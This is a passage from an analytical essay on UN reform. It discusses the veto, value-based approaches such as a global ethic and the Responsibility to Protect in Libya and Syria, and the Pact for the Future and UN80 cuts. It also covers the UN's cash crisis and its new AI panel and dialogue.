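Abolishing the veto would help much more where UN officials, rather than a great power, have to carry out the decision. Grynspan could be preparing to take office. The experts monitoring sanctions on Iran would still have a mandate, as would those who monitored sanctions on North Korea until Russia vetoed their renewal in March 2024. Russia's veto in July 2023 also ended aid agencies' authority to make UN deliveries into north-west Syria without the Syrian government's consent. None of these decisions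 required Russia or the United States to give up territory or abandon a war.

By 1990, rivalry among the permanent members had eased, while the veto remained unchanged. In November of that year the Council voted 12 to 2, with China abstaining, to authorise force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Soviet Union voted in favour, although Iraq had been its client. But better relations did not guarantee that the Council would protect people. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, it voted unanimously to withdraw most of the peacekeepers there.

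## Putting values first: a common global ethic and the Responsibility to Protect

The Security Council pulled peacekeepers out of Rwanda largely because its members did not want to risk soldiers in a country where they had few interests. No veto forced the withdrawal. Cases like this persuade some reformers to start by changing what governments and officials feel bound to do, rather than by changing voting rules. They expect better institutions to follow.

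### The case for starting with values

*Values and Principles for an Enhanced International System*, by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), gives the most complete version of this argument. They think principles work best when people follow them out of conviction rather than fear. Governments that share convictions can trust each other enough to negotiate in good faith. They also need less policing, just as a country needs fewer prisons if most of its citizens think theft is wrong. Shared principles define an institution's purpose. Rules are easy to get round when people don't believe in them. The United States has some of the world's strictest lobbying laws, but corporate lobbyists there still spend an estimated $3.4 billion a year and badly distort policy.

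Concern for other states could greatly reduce the need for enforcement. In the earlier model of two racing states, the fine needed for restraint would fall from 2 to 0.8 if each state gave the other's payoff a fifth of the weight it gave its own. But both governments must have this concern, so raising its average level helps little against biological weapons, where a single violator can do most of the harm.

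The Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith gathering in Chicago, similarly argued in *Towards a Global Ethic* (1993) that laws and treaties cannot create a better world order by themselves, because "rights without morality cannot long endure". The declaration finds the same basic commands in most religions, including the golden rule and bans on killing and stealing. Its main author, the Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng, consulted nearly 200 scholars, and 143 religious leaders signed it. According to the Berkley Center's *The Global Ethic*, Küng chose the word "ethic" to mean a way of life rather than a theory of morality.

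Even leaders who had come to Chicago seeking agreement found it hard to reach. Hinduism Today's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) reported that they did not accept Küng's draft as it stood. They thought it should reflect more views, and they wanted to help write it rather than just sign it, so it was released as an "initial" declaration.

The Earth Charter, published in 2000, came from a more political process. Governments had failed to agree on such a charter at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, so Maurice Strong, who had run the summit, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, organised a drafting process outside government. Its sixteen principles cover respect for nature, economic justice, democracy and peace, and call for the elimination of nuclear and biological weapons. Governments meeting in Johannesburg in 2002 removed a reference to the charter from their summit declaration.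 In 2003 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, recognised it as an important ethical framework. The charter ends with an appeal to states to turn its principles into a binding treaty, which they have not done.

*Multilateralism isn’t just short of cash, it’s short of purpose* (Harper, 2025), an essay published by Columbia University, applies the argument to the UN's present troubles. Harper compares the UN's agencies to bricks, and human rights and international law to the mortar between them, and argues that governments still want the agencies but many now dispute the rights and law. Harper proposes adding ethics, a way of reasoning together that lets states criticise each other without all accepting the same rules. For example, other governments could tell one that criminalises homosexuality that it is wrong and still work with it on other problems.

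Harper, like Lopez-Claros and colleagues, puts values first, but they want nearly opposite kinds of values. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want principles that states hold so firmly that they rarely need to be compelled to follow them. Harper wants an ethic loose enough for every state to accept, which would be easier to agree on but would reduce the need for enforcement much less. Harper also treats the UN's shortage of money as a symptom of discontent over who defines the world order. That may be true of some governments, but the United States, which owes the UN the most, did more than any other country to define the present order.

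### What value-based reform would do in practice

Some value-based reforms could begin immediately. Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose teaching a common set of values in schools and in the training of heads of state, cabinets and international civil servants. They also propose an Office of Ethical Assessment to tell the General Assembly which of these values a proposed law would affect. The Assembly could create this advisory office without amending the Charter, but it does not currently pass laws, so the office would have none to assess.

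In *Meaningful UN Security Council Reform Requires Aligning Principles and Practices*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Jennifer Parlamis, a professor of organisation development, suggests that talks on the Council should begin by reaffirming the UN's principles. This would be an easy early success, and negotiators could then judge each plan against principles such as the sovereign equality of states. Parlamis concludes that only abolishing permanent seats and the veto would meet this standard. But the permanent five have affirmed sovereign equality since 1945, in the same Charter that gives them a veto, and nothing suggests that affirming it again would make them more troubled by the contradiction.

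Much of what Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose is structural, including binding world legislation, courts that every state must accept and an international peace force. They also describe the world as already "norm rich" but short of institutions to interpret and enforce its norms. If so, the world does not lack agreed principles, and their evidence supports the institutional explanation at least as well as their own. They can reply that governments have signed these principles without internalising them, but their argument then depends on knowing how a signed principle becomes a government's habit.

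### How norms spread among states

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe this process in three stages. They use "norm" to mean a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. A norm emerges when committed individuals, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade a few governments to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan businessman who saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for the protection of wounded soldiers and helped found what became the Red Cross. Once enough states have accepted the norm, it "cascades" through the rest. Governments then adopt it even without much pressure at home, because they want to be seen as legitimate, to fit in and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

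Votes for women followed this pattern. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to grant them, and then about 48 more did so in twenty years. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on landmines, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have accepted a norm, though they admit that nobody has a good theory of why cascades start when they do.

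They add that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For global risks, this qualification matters more than the one-third rule. More than 70 states, over a third of the total, have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Most of the world could likewise adopt a norm against building a dangerous technology while the few countries able to build it do not.

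A cascade can also reverse. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26, after between 13 and 23 years as members, because they feared a Russian attack. That threat had made the norm riskier to keep, though their publics had not obviously come to care less about civilians.

The theory also poses a problem for anyone who wants to settle values before starting on institutions, since institutions usually help to spread the values that are supposed to sustain them. Finnemore and Sikkink find that in most cases a norm has to enter the rules of particular organisations before it can cascade, because those rules define what counts as a violation and help states coordinate their disapproval. Women's suffrage was an exception.

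### Coexistence, common purposes and whose values they are

How much states need to share depends on what they are trying to do. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, thought that states form a society, rather than just a system of rivals, when they recognise some common interests and values and consider themselves bound by common rules. He observed that states very often judge it in their interest to obey these rules. *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull* stresses that he did not expect them to obey against their interests.

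Bull distinguished two views of how much the states in this society agree on. On the pluralist view, they agree only on what they need to coexist, such as respecting borders, keeping promises and limiting violence. On the solidarist view, they also share purposes, such as protecting human rights, and will act together to enforce them. In a 1966 essay, Bull judged solidarism premature. He feared that enforcing a consensus that did not exist would damage the modest rules states already accepted.

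Reducing the risk of nuclear war may need only the pluralist minimum, since two governments that despise each other's way of life can both want to survive. Accepting foreign inspections or making real sacrifices to help strangers requires more shared values. A reformer who insists on a complete global ethic before any cooperation on dangerous technology may therefore be asking for more agreement than the problem requires.

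The solidarist view also raises the question of whose purposes become the common ones. Mail & Guardian's *UN reform* (2026), a South African opinion article, complains that Western views have dominated the UN and calls for "civilizational balance". The complaint has roots in the history of European empires, which claimed to be spreading civilisation. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that racial superiority and imperialism were also norms, and that their supporters thought they were good.

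Harper's history of human rights treaties strengthens the objection. Between the late 1940s and the early 2000s, governments often had to respect rights to receive development money and join the groups of states that made decisions. They may have signed the treaties for those benefits without internalising the values, and some became openly hostile to the treaties once China and others offered money with fewer conditions. But powerful countries did not invent all of these norms. African and Asian states were the main force behind the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which condemned practices that were then legal in parts of the United States.

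### Are values becoming more alike?

In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev tested whether globalisation has brought the world's values closer together. They analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds of the World Values Survey since 1981. They put each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers for each country and measured the spread of the country averages. If three countries averaged 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one round and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in a later one, the spread would have doubled, although the overall average would still be 0.5.

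The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Neighbouring countries became more alike, while the largest gaps opened between rich Western countries and everyone else. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

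Some countries diverged even while moving in the same direction. Hong Kong and Canada both became more tolerant of homosexuality between 2000 and 2020, but Canada changed faster, so the gap between them grew by half. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, another survey, of 25,422 people in 90 societies, is consistent with countries loosening their norms at the same time and still differing.

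The result does not seem to come from new countries joining the survey, since Jackson and Medvedev also found it among countries that took part repeatedly. In a fixed group of 33 countries, the gap in values widened from the 1990s to the 2000s but did not change significantly from the 2000s to the 2010s.

This is evidence against the idea that trade and television would produce a common ethic, but it is less relevant to global risks. Countries diverged most on seven questions, which concern sexuality, divorce, abortion, prostitution, suicide, euthanasia and how to bring up children. People can disagree about all of these and still want to avoid a pandemic. The survey also measured citizens' opinions, but governments decide whether to admit inspectors. Vague wording can hide this sort of disagreement. The 1993 declaration forbids "any kind of sexual immorality" without defining it, so people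 with opposite views on homosexuality could sign it with a clear conscience.

### What 193 governments agreed about AI

In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The document sets out four broad values, including human dignity and care for the environment, and ten principles, such as safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight. It also says that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' social behaviour, and that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines.

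If values have been diverging for forty years, near-universal agreement on a text like this needs explaining. Countries probably agreed partly because they do share some broad aims, and hardly any government wants AI that is unsafe or out of human control. Agreeing also required little of them, because the Recommendation is not binding, it has no inspectors, and member states mainly have to report on what they are doing. China adopted it while running one of the world's largest camera surveillance systems. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

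The signatures therefore show that governments were willing to be seen supporting these principles, not that they intended to follow them. That public support still has some value. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that one can detect a norm in the excuses of those who break it. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep landmines in Korea, it accepted that keeping them needed justification. Critics of a surveillance programme can quote UNESCO's text, and dozens of governments have used the agency's questionnaire to review their own AI laws, though most of them wanted to do so anyway. Better evidence of a shared value would be a government giving up something useful because of it, and AI ethics has produced few clear examples so far.

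### The Responsibility to Protect

The UN's most ambitious attempt to turn a shared value into action is the Responsibility to Protect. It grew out of the failures in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, in an area the UN had declared safe. In 2001 an international commission sponsored by Canada proposed thinking of sovereignty as a state's duty to protect its own people, a duty that passes to other states if the state will not fulfill it.

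World leaders accepted a version of the Responsibility to Protect at a UN summit in September 2005, without a vote. Each state accepted a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states would help by peaceful means. If these were inadequate and a government was "manifestly failing" to protect its people, states were prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis". The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 had already given it a right to intervene in a member state over such crimes, so the idea was not purely Western.

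To reach consensus, negotiators dropped two of the commission's proposals: criteria for using force, and a request that the permanent five not veto action against atrocities when their own vital interests were not at stake. John Bolton, the American ambassador, had insisted that the text must not create a legal obligation to intervene. In Bull's terms, states adopted a solidarist principle but left a pluralist institution, the existing Council, to decide each case. The text placed a firm duty on each government towards its own people and made a much looser promise about everyone else's.

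### Libya

The Security Council first authorised force against a functioning government to protect civilians in 2011. An uprising against Muammar Gaddafi had begun in Libya that February, and the Council quickly and unanimously imposed sanctions. By mid-March his army was approaching the rebel city of Benghazi and he was threatening to show his opponents no mercy. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

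American, British and French strikes began two days later and stopped the advance. NATO then took command and kept bombing for seven months. France dropped weapons to the rebels. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that the operation had to continue as long as Gaddafi was in power. Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, but the rebels refused it because it did not require him to leave. The rebels captured and killed him in October.

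South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, joined Russia and China in complaining that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one to overthrow a government. NATO's defenders replied that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi, who had attacked them, still commanded an army. The resolution allowed a wide range of action, but it did not mention removing him and probably would not have passed if it had. In 2016 a committee of the British House of Commons concluded that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change. The committee was judging in hindsight, and nobody can know what the army would have done in Benghazi. But Libya fell into years of civil war, which made the intervention hard to defend even to people who had supported it.

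### Syria

By October 2011 the Syrian government had killed more than 2,700 people in putting down protests. Under a European draft resolution, the Council would have condemned the repression and considered its options, including non-military measures, after 30 days. Nine members voted in favour, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from its experience in Libya.

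The Council's vote on 4 February 2012 provides a rough check on the Libyan explanation for these earlier votes. The new draft supported an Arab League plan for a political transition and stated that nothing in it authorised the use of force. India and South Africa voted in favour, which suggests that fear of another Libya had been a real reason for their doubts. Russia and China vetoed this draft too, although all thirteen other members voted for it. In July 2012 they vetoed a threat of sanctions, and in May 2014 a request for the International Criminal Court to investigate.

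Russia had other reasons to protect Bashar al-Assad, who bought Russian weapons and hosted the Russian navy's only Mediterranean base. Russia and China had also vetoed drafts on repression in Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, years before the bombing of Libya. The Libya intervention made the vetoes on Syria easier to justify and may have hardened Russian views, but it probably did not cause them. The UN's human rights office later estimated that the Syrian war killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

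### Where the Responsibility to Protect stands now

The Responsibility to Protect has survived, but it has not regained the consensus of 2005, when the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. In 2021, even making it a permanent item on the Assembly's agenda required a vote. The result was 115 in favour, 15 against and 28 abstentions, with Russia and China voting against.

António Guterres called the Responsibility to Protect "an unfulfilled promise" in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025). A year later, he urged governments to act "before warning signs become mass graves" in a speech to the General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026). The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) counts speakers on behalf of 89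 countries in that debate, fewer than half of the UN's members. Governments that stay silent do not necessarily oppose the norm, but they are not putting much effort into it.

### Was the value missing, applied selectively or left without machinery?

States may never have fully shared the values behind the Responsibility to Protect. No government defends genocide in the Assembly, but the 2005 text joined the widely shared belief that mass murder is wrong to a much more contested one, that outsiders may use force to stop it. Many former colonies regard non-intervention as a moral principle too, because it protects them from stronger countries. Even states that want a massacre to stop may be unwilling to lose soldiers to stop it, as the Council's members were in Rwanda.

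Critics of the intervention in Libya more often complain of selectivity. Three days before the vote on Libya, Saudi-led forces entered Bahrain to support a monarchy that was suppressing protests, and the Council did nothing. Bahrain's repression was on a far smaller scale, but the country also hosted an American naval base. The American vetoes over Gaza and the Russian vetoes over Syria are more serious examples. Some selectivity is defensible, since intervening against a nuclear power could kill more people than it saved. That risk can justify not sending troops, but it doesn't justify refusing to condemn or investigate abuses. A permanent member that blocks condemnation or investigation of an ally, but demands it for an enemy, is probably protecting the ally rather than trying to avoid a deadlier war.

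Applying the Responsibility to Protect selectively also damages the value behind it. Officials in a small state who see the principle used only against governments without powerful allies have good reason to treat it as a weapon. Their distrust then makes it harder to agree on a response to the next case, even when a massacre is real and nobody has a hidden motive.

The remaining diagnosis is that the Security Council lacks the means to carry out and supervise its own mandates. In Libya it had to rely on NATO's forces and had little control over how NATO used them. In November 2011 Brazil proposed a "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor such operations and hold those conducting them accountable. Western governments showed little enthusiasm, and Brazil soon stopped promoting the idea. The Council could also have given the mandate an end date, as it does for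 peacekeeping missions and did for the Gaza force in 2025. NATO would then have needed Russian and Chinese consent to continue once Benghazi was safe. Neither change requires amending the Charter. These changes might have preserved some trust, but they might also have left Gaddafi in power and the war unfinished, or led NATO's members to refuse the task.

Stronger UN institutions would have done little for Syria. A UN army under the Security Council's orders would not have been deployed, because Russia would not allow even a threat of sanctions. The main obstacle was Russia's interest in its ally, but even without the veto, states would still have had to be willing to fight a government with Russian support.

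Elsewhere, limited institutional means have been enough. allAfrica's *A Growing Gap Between Principle and Implementation* counts mediation in Kenya and The Gambia among the successes of the Responsibility to Protect. In Kenya, violence after the December 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people before Kofi Annan, leading a team for the African Union, persuaded the rival leaders to share power. In The Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. West African governments sent mediators and then troops across the border, and the Security Council unanimously backed their efforts, though without authorising force. Jammeh went into exile within days. Neighbouring governments wanted him gone and were strong enough to make him leave, and no permanent member of the Council had a reason to protect him.

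## The Pact for the Future and UN80: reform without changing the Charter

The mediators in Kenya and the West African troops in The Gambia acted without any new UN powers. Many reformers see little chance of amending the Charter and want the UN to do more with its existing powers and voting rules. António Guterres made two large attempts at this as Secretary-General. The first led to the Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in 2024. The second is UN80, the programme of cuts and reorganisation he began in 2025.

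### From Our Common Agenda to the Pact

On the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, governments asked Guterres how the organisation should deal with present and future dangers. His answer, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), made about 90 proposals, including a regular report on global risks, an envoy for future generations and a summit to agree on a programme. Almost none would have changed the Charter. A possible exception was a plan to revive the Trusteeship Council, inactive since the last trust territory became independent in 1994, to represent future generations.

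Guterres also appointed an advisory board led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. Its April 2023 report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, was bolder than his own and called for a conference to review the Charter, focused on the Security Council. Governments left the conference out of the Pact. They agreed that the Council should grow, without saying by how many seats, and promised more talks on the veto, including limits to its use.

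The Pact has 56 "actions" and two annexes, one on digital technology and one on future generations. On 22 September 2024, just before the General Assembly adopted it, Russia proposed an amendment against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Its motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia had no veto in the Assembly, but it had little at stake because the Pact is not legally binding.

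### What happened to the emergency platform

Guterres's best argument for an "emergency platform", a standing procedure for bringing governments, agencies and companies together in a crisis, was Covid-19. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The Security Council did not pass its first resolution on it until 1 July, after the United States and China had argued for weeks over whether to mention WHO. The pandemic also closed schools, disrupted trade and pushed poor countries into debt, and no single agency was responsible for dealing with all of these problems.

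Guterres explained the procedure in a policy brief in March 2023. He wanted the Assembly to authorise the Secretary-General in advance to convene a platform whenever a "complex global shock" occurred. The platform would be temporary and could not overrule a government or an agency.

Many governments, particularly in developing countries, disliked the idea of an automatic response. They feared that an official's decision to declare an emergency could become a pretext for interfering in their affairs. After Libya, this was a reasonable worry about any broadly worded mandate. Some also thought a platform would duplicate existing bodies' work. In the end, Action 54 of the Pact asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to such shocks.

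| | Guterres's proposal, 2023 | Action 54 of the Pact, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Secretary-General, using authority granted in advance | No new authority; the Secretary-General keeps the existing power to convene states |
| Which events | Pandemics, cyberattacks, broken supply chains, events in space and others nobody has foreseen | Shocks that hit a large share of countries and people; an armed conflict alone does not count |
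| What participants do | Promise specific help and account for whether they gave it | No such duty |

Guterres could already convene meetings without the new authority. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up food and fuel prices, he set up a crisis group of UN agencies and development banks on his own initiative. That July, the UN and Turkey brokered a deal under which ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes of grain and other food out of Ukrainian ports. The deal ended a year later because Russia pulled out, which a platform could not have prevented. A platform might still have saved time at the start of a fast-moving crisis, but only with the advance authority that states refused to give.

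Guterres also promised standard operating procedures for complex shocks by December 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Such procedures can specify whom UN staff should call and in what order, but they cannot oblige a government to attend or contribute.

### The UN Global Risk Report

The proposal for a regular risk report was more successful, and the UN published the first edition in July 2025. It was based on a 2024 survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries from government, business, universities and civil society. Respondents identified eleven risks as very important and poorly prepared for, including AI, cyberattacks, new pandemics and misinformation. In the report's preface, the United Nations (2024) warned that no country, company or institution could confront these dangers alone.

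The second edition was due by December 2026 and came out on 15 September. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries, who rated failure to act on climate change as the most important of 28 risks. However, the headline on the UN news service's story, carried by allAfrica (2026), said that the world feared major war more than anything else. *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that war had risen 16 places since 2024 in a different ranking, which measured how soon people expected each risk to materialise. About 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven years.

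Respondents thought international institutions were least ready for technological risks. Out of 28 risks, AI and other frontier technologies ranked 24th for preparedness, cybersecurity breakdown 26th, and accidents with geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) 27th. These rankings are only relative, so the world could be badly prepared even for the risk in first place, and a risk can move down the list simply because people have become more worried about something else. However, the survey did find a real loss of interest in pandemics. They and other biological threats fell out of the top ten in every region while governments were still negotiating the missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

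Respondents said that weak governance and coordination, a lack of political consensus and eroding trust stood in the way of managing these risks. Their answers give some support to each explanation of the UN's weakness. Respondents also considered joint action by governments the most effective remedy, which is not surprising because some of them worked for governments or the UN.

### What UN80 has changed

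UN80 consists of a search for savings, a review of mandates and a plan to reorganise departments and agencies. A mandate is a task that member states give the UN, usually in a resolution. Presenting the review in August 2025, Guterres told the Assembly that the UN had supported 27,000 meetings the previous year and that the Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports, one in five of which had fewer than 1,000 downloads. He could point out the waste, but only the member states can retire a mandate, and most mandates exist because a government wanted them. A similar review that began in 2006 faded out two years later, having achieved little.

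*Shifting Paradigms*, the reorganisation plan published that September, proposed combining the Secretariat's departments for political affairs and peace operations. It also suggested looking at merging the UN Development Programme with the office that manages projects for other agencies, and the UN Population Fund with UN Women. The Secretary-General cannot order any of these mergers, because the bodies answer to governments. By Ryan's count, the UN80 programme had grown to 87 actions in 31 work packages by November.

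The cuts have gone faster. Guterres proposed cutting the 2026 budget by 15%, and the Assembly settled on about 7%. Global Issues reported that the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts by October 2026, partly through voluntary departures. More than 2,000 jobs had moved from cities such as New York and Geneva to cheaper ones, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. For 2027, Guterres has proposed cutting the budget by another 1.2%, downgrading 14 senior posts and moving more jobs, with the largest group going to Nairobi. The United States wants much larger cuts. A State Department spokesman spoke of cutting more than $1 billion and identified 4,000 posts that could go, according to IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026).

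Agencies that rely on voluntary contributions have lost even more staff. The UN refugee agency had 16,126 budgeted posts in 2025, has 12,051 this year and plans for 8,540 in 2027, a fall of 47% in two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNHCR to face major budget, staff cuts*. Cuts this large are more likely to come from a shortage of money than from a plan to improve the agency.

### The cash crisis

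The UN collected only 76.7% of its regular-budget dues in 2025 and ended the year with a record $1.57 billion unpaid. That autumn it borrowed $250 million from its reserve fund to help pay September's salaries, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals. It still nearly ran out of cash in December, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary by the financial controller Jose Navarro.

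The United States caused most of the shortfall. It paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025. That October it agreed to pay $682 million for peacekeeping, about half of its dues for the year, and the UN prepared to cut a quarter of its troops and other peacekeeping staff worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All* (2025). The Trump administration paid $160 million in February 2026 and another $827 million in September. The United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget, $2.38 billion for current peacekeeping missions and $528 million for closed ones, according to Karymova's *Дюжаррик* (2026), a Russian news report quoting the UN's spokesman.

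In October members owed a total of $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, according to Bhardwaj's *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (2026). The United States therefore accounted for roughly nine tenths of the regular budget debt and seven tenths of the peacekeeping debt. Other countries owed a larger share of the peacekeeping debt, so a gap would remain there even if Washington paid in full.

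Only a small part of the American debt reflects stated objections to particular UN work. In August Reuters put "policy-based withholdings" at $153.4 million out of more than $4 billion, including money for the UN's Human Rights Council and its agency for Palestinian refugees. Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026) reported that the administration has demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for its continued support. The rest of the debt therefore also gives the administration bargaining power.

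In January 2026 President Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. Ryan counts 31 of them as UN entities, including the UN climate convention, UN Women and the UN Population Fund. Some of these UN entities, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are parts of the Secretariat and have no members, so the United States can only stop taking part in their work or stop giving them money. Doing so does not reduce its legal share of the regular budget, which pays for such departments.

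Even when donors pay, they limit what the UN can do by earmarking the money for specific purposes. Guterres has said that they earmarked 85% of voluntary contributions in 2023. If an agency has $10 million for a vaccination project in one country and an epidemic starts in a neighboring country, it may have to appeal for new funds, although it already has money, staff and vaccines nearby.

### Why the new credit rule helped more than the cuts

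Cutting the UN's budget does little to fix a shortfall caused by its largest contributor not paying, because the cut also reduces what every other member owes. Suppose the United States, which owes 22% of the regular budget, paid nothing and everyone else paid in full. A budget of $3.45 billion would then bring in $2.69 billion. If the General Assembly cut the budget to $2.69 billion to match, the UN would collect only $2.10 billion. After each further cut, 22% of the budget would still be unpaid.

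The UN could escape this spiral by charging its members for the full budget but spending only what it expects to collect. The old rule on credits penalised this, but a four-year trial that the Assembly approved in June 2026 removes the penalty. The UN's controller said, according to Xinhua, that without the trial the organisation would have had to give up $225 million in peacekeeping funds in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million in peacekeeping funds in July 2027.

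*UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Guterres called the change "critical for our immediate operational continuity", especially in peacekeeping. The change is the clearest recent success of technical reform. It spares the UN a loss of known size, and members made it through an Assembly decision. Members that had paid also made a modest sacrifice by giving up credits that would have lowered their next bills.

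The job cuts did not solve the cash shortage they were meant to ease. A 7% cut in the regular budget saves about $260 million a year, which is less than one month's spending and a sixth of what members owed at the end of 2025. The American payment in September was nearly three times that annual saving.

The cuts may have helped to secure that payment by showing Washington that the UN was serious about reform. The timing fits, but the State Department did not explain why it was paying, and some Republicans in Congress thought the administration should have withheld more. The cuts may also have done harm. Ryan reports that the UN human rights office lost 16.7% of its posts, a larger share than the UN's work on development or on peace and security lost. With fewer staff, the office can monitor fewer governments, so the budget decision has a political effect.

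### A political problem treated as an administrative one?

New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls UN80 "reform without redesign". Its paper *Unlocking Reform Capacity* credits the programme with real administrative intent but objects that a shortage of cash drives it, while the UN's purpose and priorities go largely unexamined. It also says that member states ask for efficiency but resist structural change. But the paper's ten recommendations would need no new mandates. The Center asks governments to take charge of reform and decide what the UN should stop doing, which they could do under the present Charter.

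The Global Observatory's *The UN's Coherence Paradox*, published by the International Peace Institute, argues that *Shifting Paradigms* has no means of enforcing its ideas. For example, the plan calls for more flexible funding but has no answer to donors who continue to earmark their contributions. The essay proposes independent audits and tying budgets to cooperation between agencies, and it cites South Africa, where the government forced racially segregated universities to integrate after apartheid. But the South African government had authority over those universities, and nobody has similar authority over the UN's agencies, which, as the essay acknowledges, each have their own governing body.

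The Global Observatory's *UN80 and the Reckoning Ahead* draws on a 2021 review that consulted more than 200 practitioners about cooperation between UN bodies in individual countries. The review found that leadership mattered most. Cooperation worked under any formal structure when the heads of agencies and missions respected each other and shared a purpose, and no structure could make up for a lack of that respect and purpose. Practitioners may overestimate the importance of their leaders, but the finding is a reason to doubt that merging departments alone will achieve much.

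Jordan Ryan, who led that review, wrote both Global Observatory essays and the Toda Peace Institute paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The essays are mainly about how UN officials behave and whether agencies cooperate, which better managers could help with. The Toda paper is instead about the veto, the distribution of authority and dependence on one large funder, which managers can do little to change. Ryan calls UN80 "a plan for a better twentieth-century organisation".

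Defenders of technical reform can reply that it is the only kind governments have recently agreed on, and that it keeps services running in the meantime. A UN that cannot pay its staff will not feed refugees or monitor a ceasefire, whatever happens to the Security Council. Guterres told the budget committee in October that the Secretariat had moved "from proposals to implementation", and listed a consolidated payroll and shared administrative offices in New York and Bangkok. These improvements are real, but they mostly make existing work cheaper and have little to do with preventing a war or containing a dangerous technology.

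Ryan himself gives an example that partly supports this defence. Resident coordinators, the UN's senior officials in developing countries, used to work for the UN Development Programme, one of the agencies they had to coordinate. In 2019 the UN separated their role from the programme to make them more impartial. Ryan says this produced "measurable improvements in coordination" but was held back by chronic underfunding and cost more than expected. He sees a familiar pattern in which the UN begins a radical change, underfunds it, laments the result and launches another reform.

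His remedy is a "reinvention" of the UN, including limits on the veto and funding that depends less on any single country. The emergency platform is a discouraging precedent, because governments refused to give Guterres standing authority to convene one even though it could not have overruled any of them. Ryan hopes that a coalition of middle powers, such as Canada, the Nordic countries, Japan, Kenya and South Africa, will push for change where the great powers will not. The large donors among them could begin by earmarking less of their own money, which they can do without anyone else's consent.

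## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

Governments refused António Guterres a standing emergency procedure in the Pact for the Future, but in the Pact's annex on digital technology they promised two new bodies for AI, neither of which can give orders to states or companies. One is a panel of experts that assesses what AI can do and what harm it might cause. The other is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss how to govern it.

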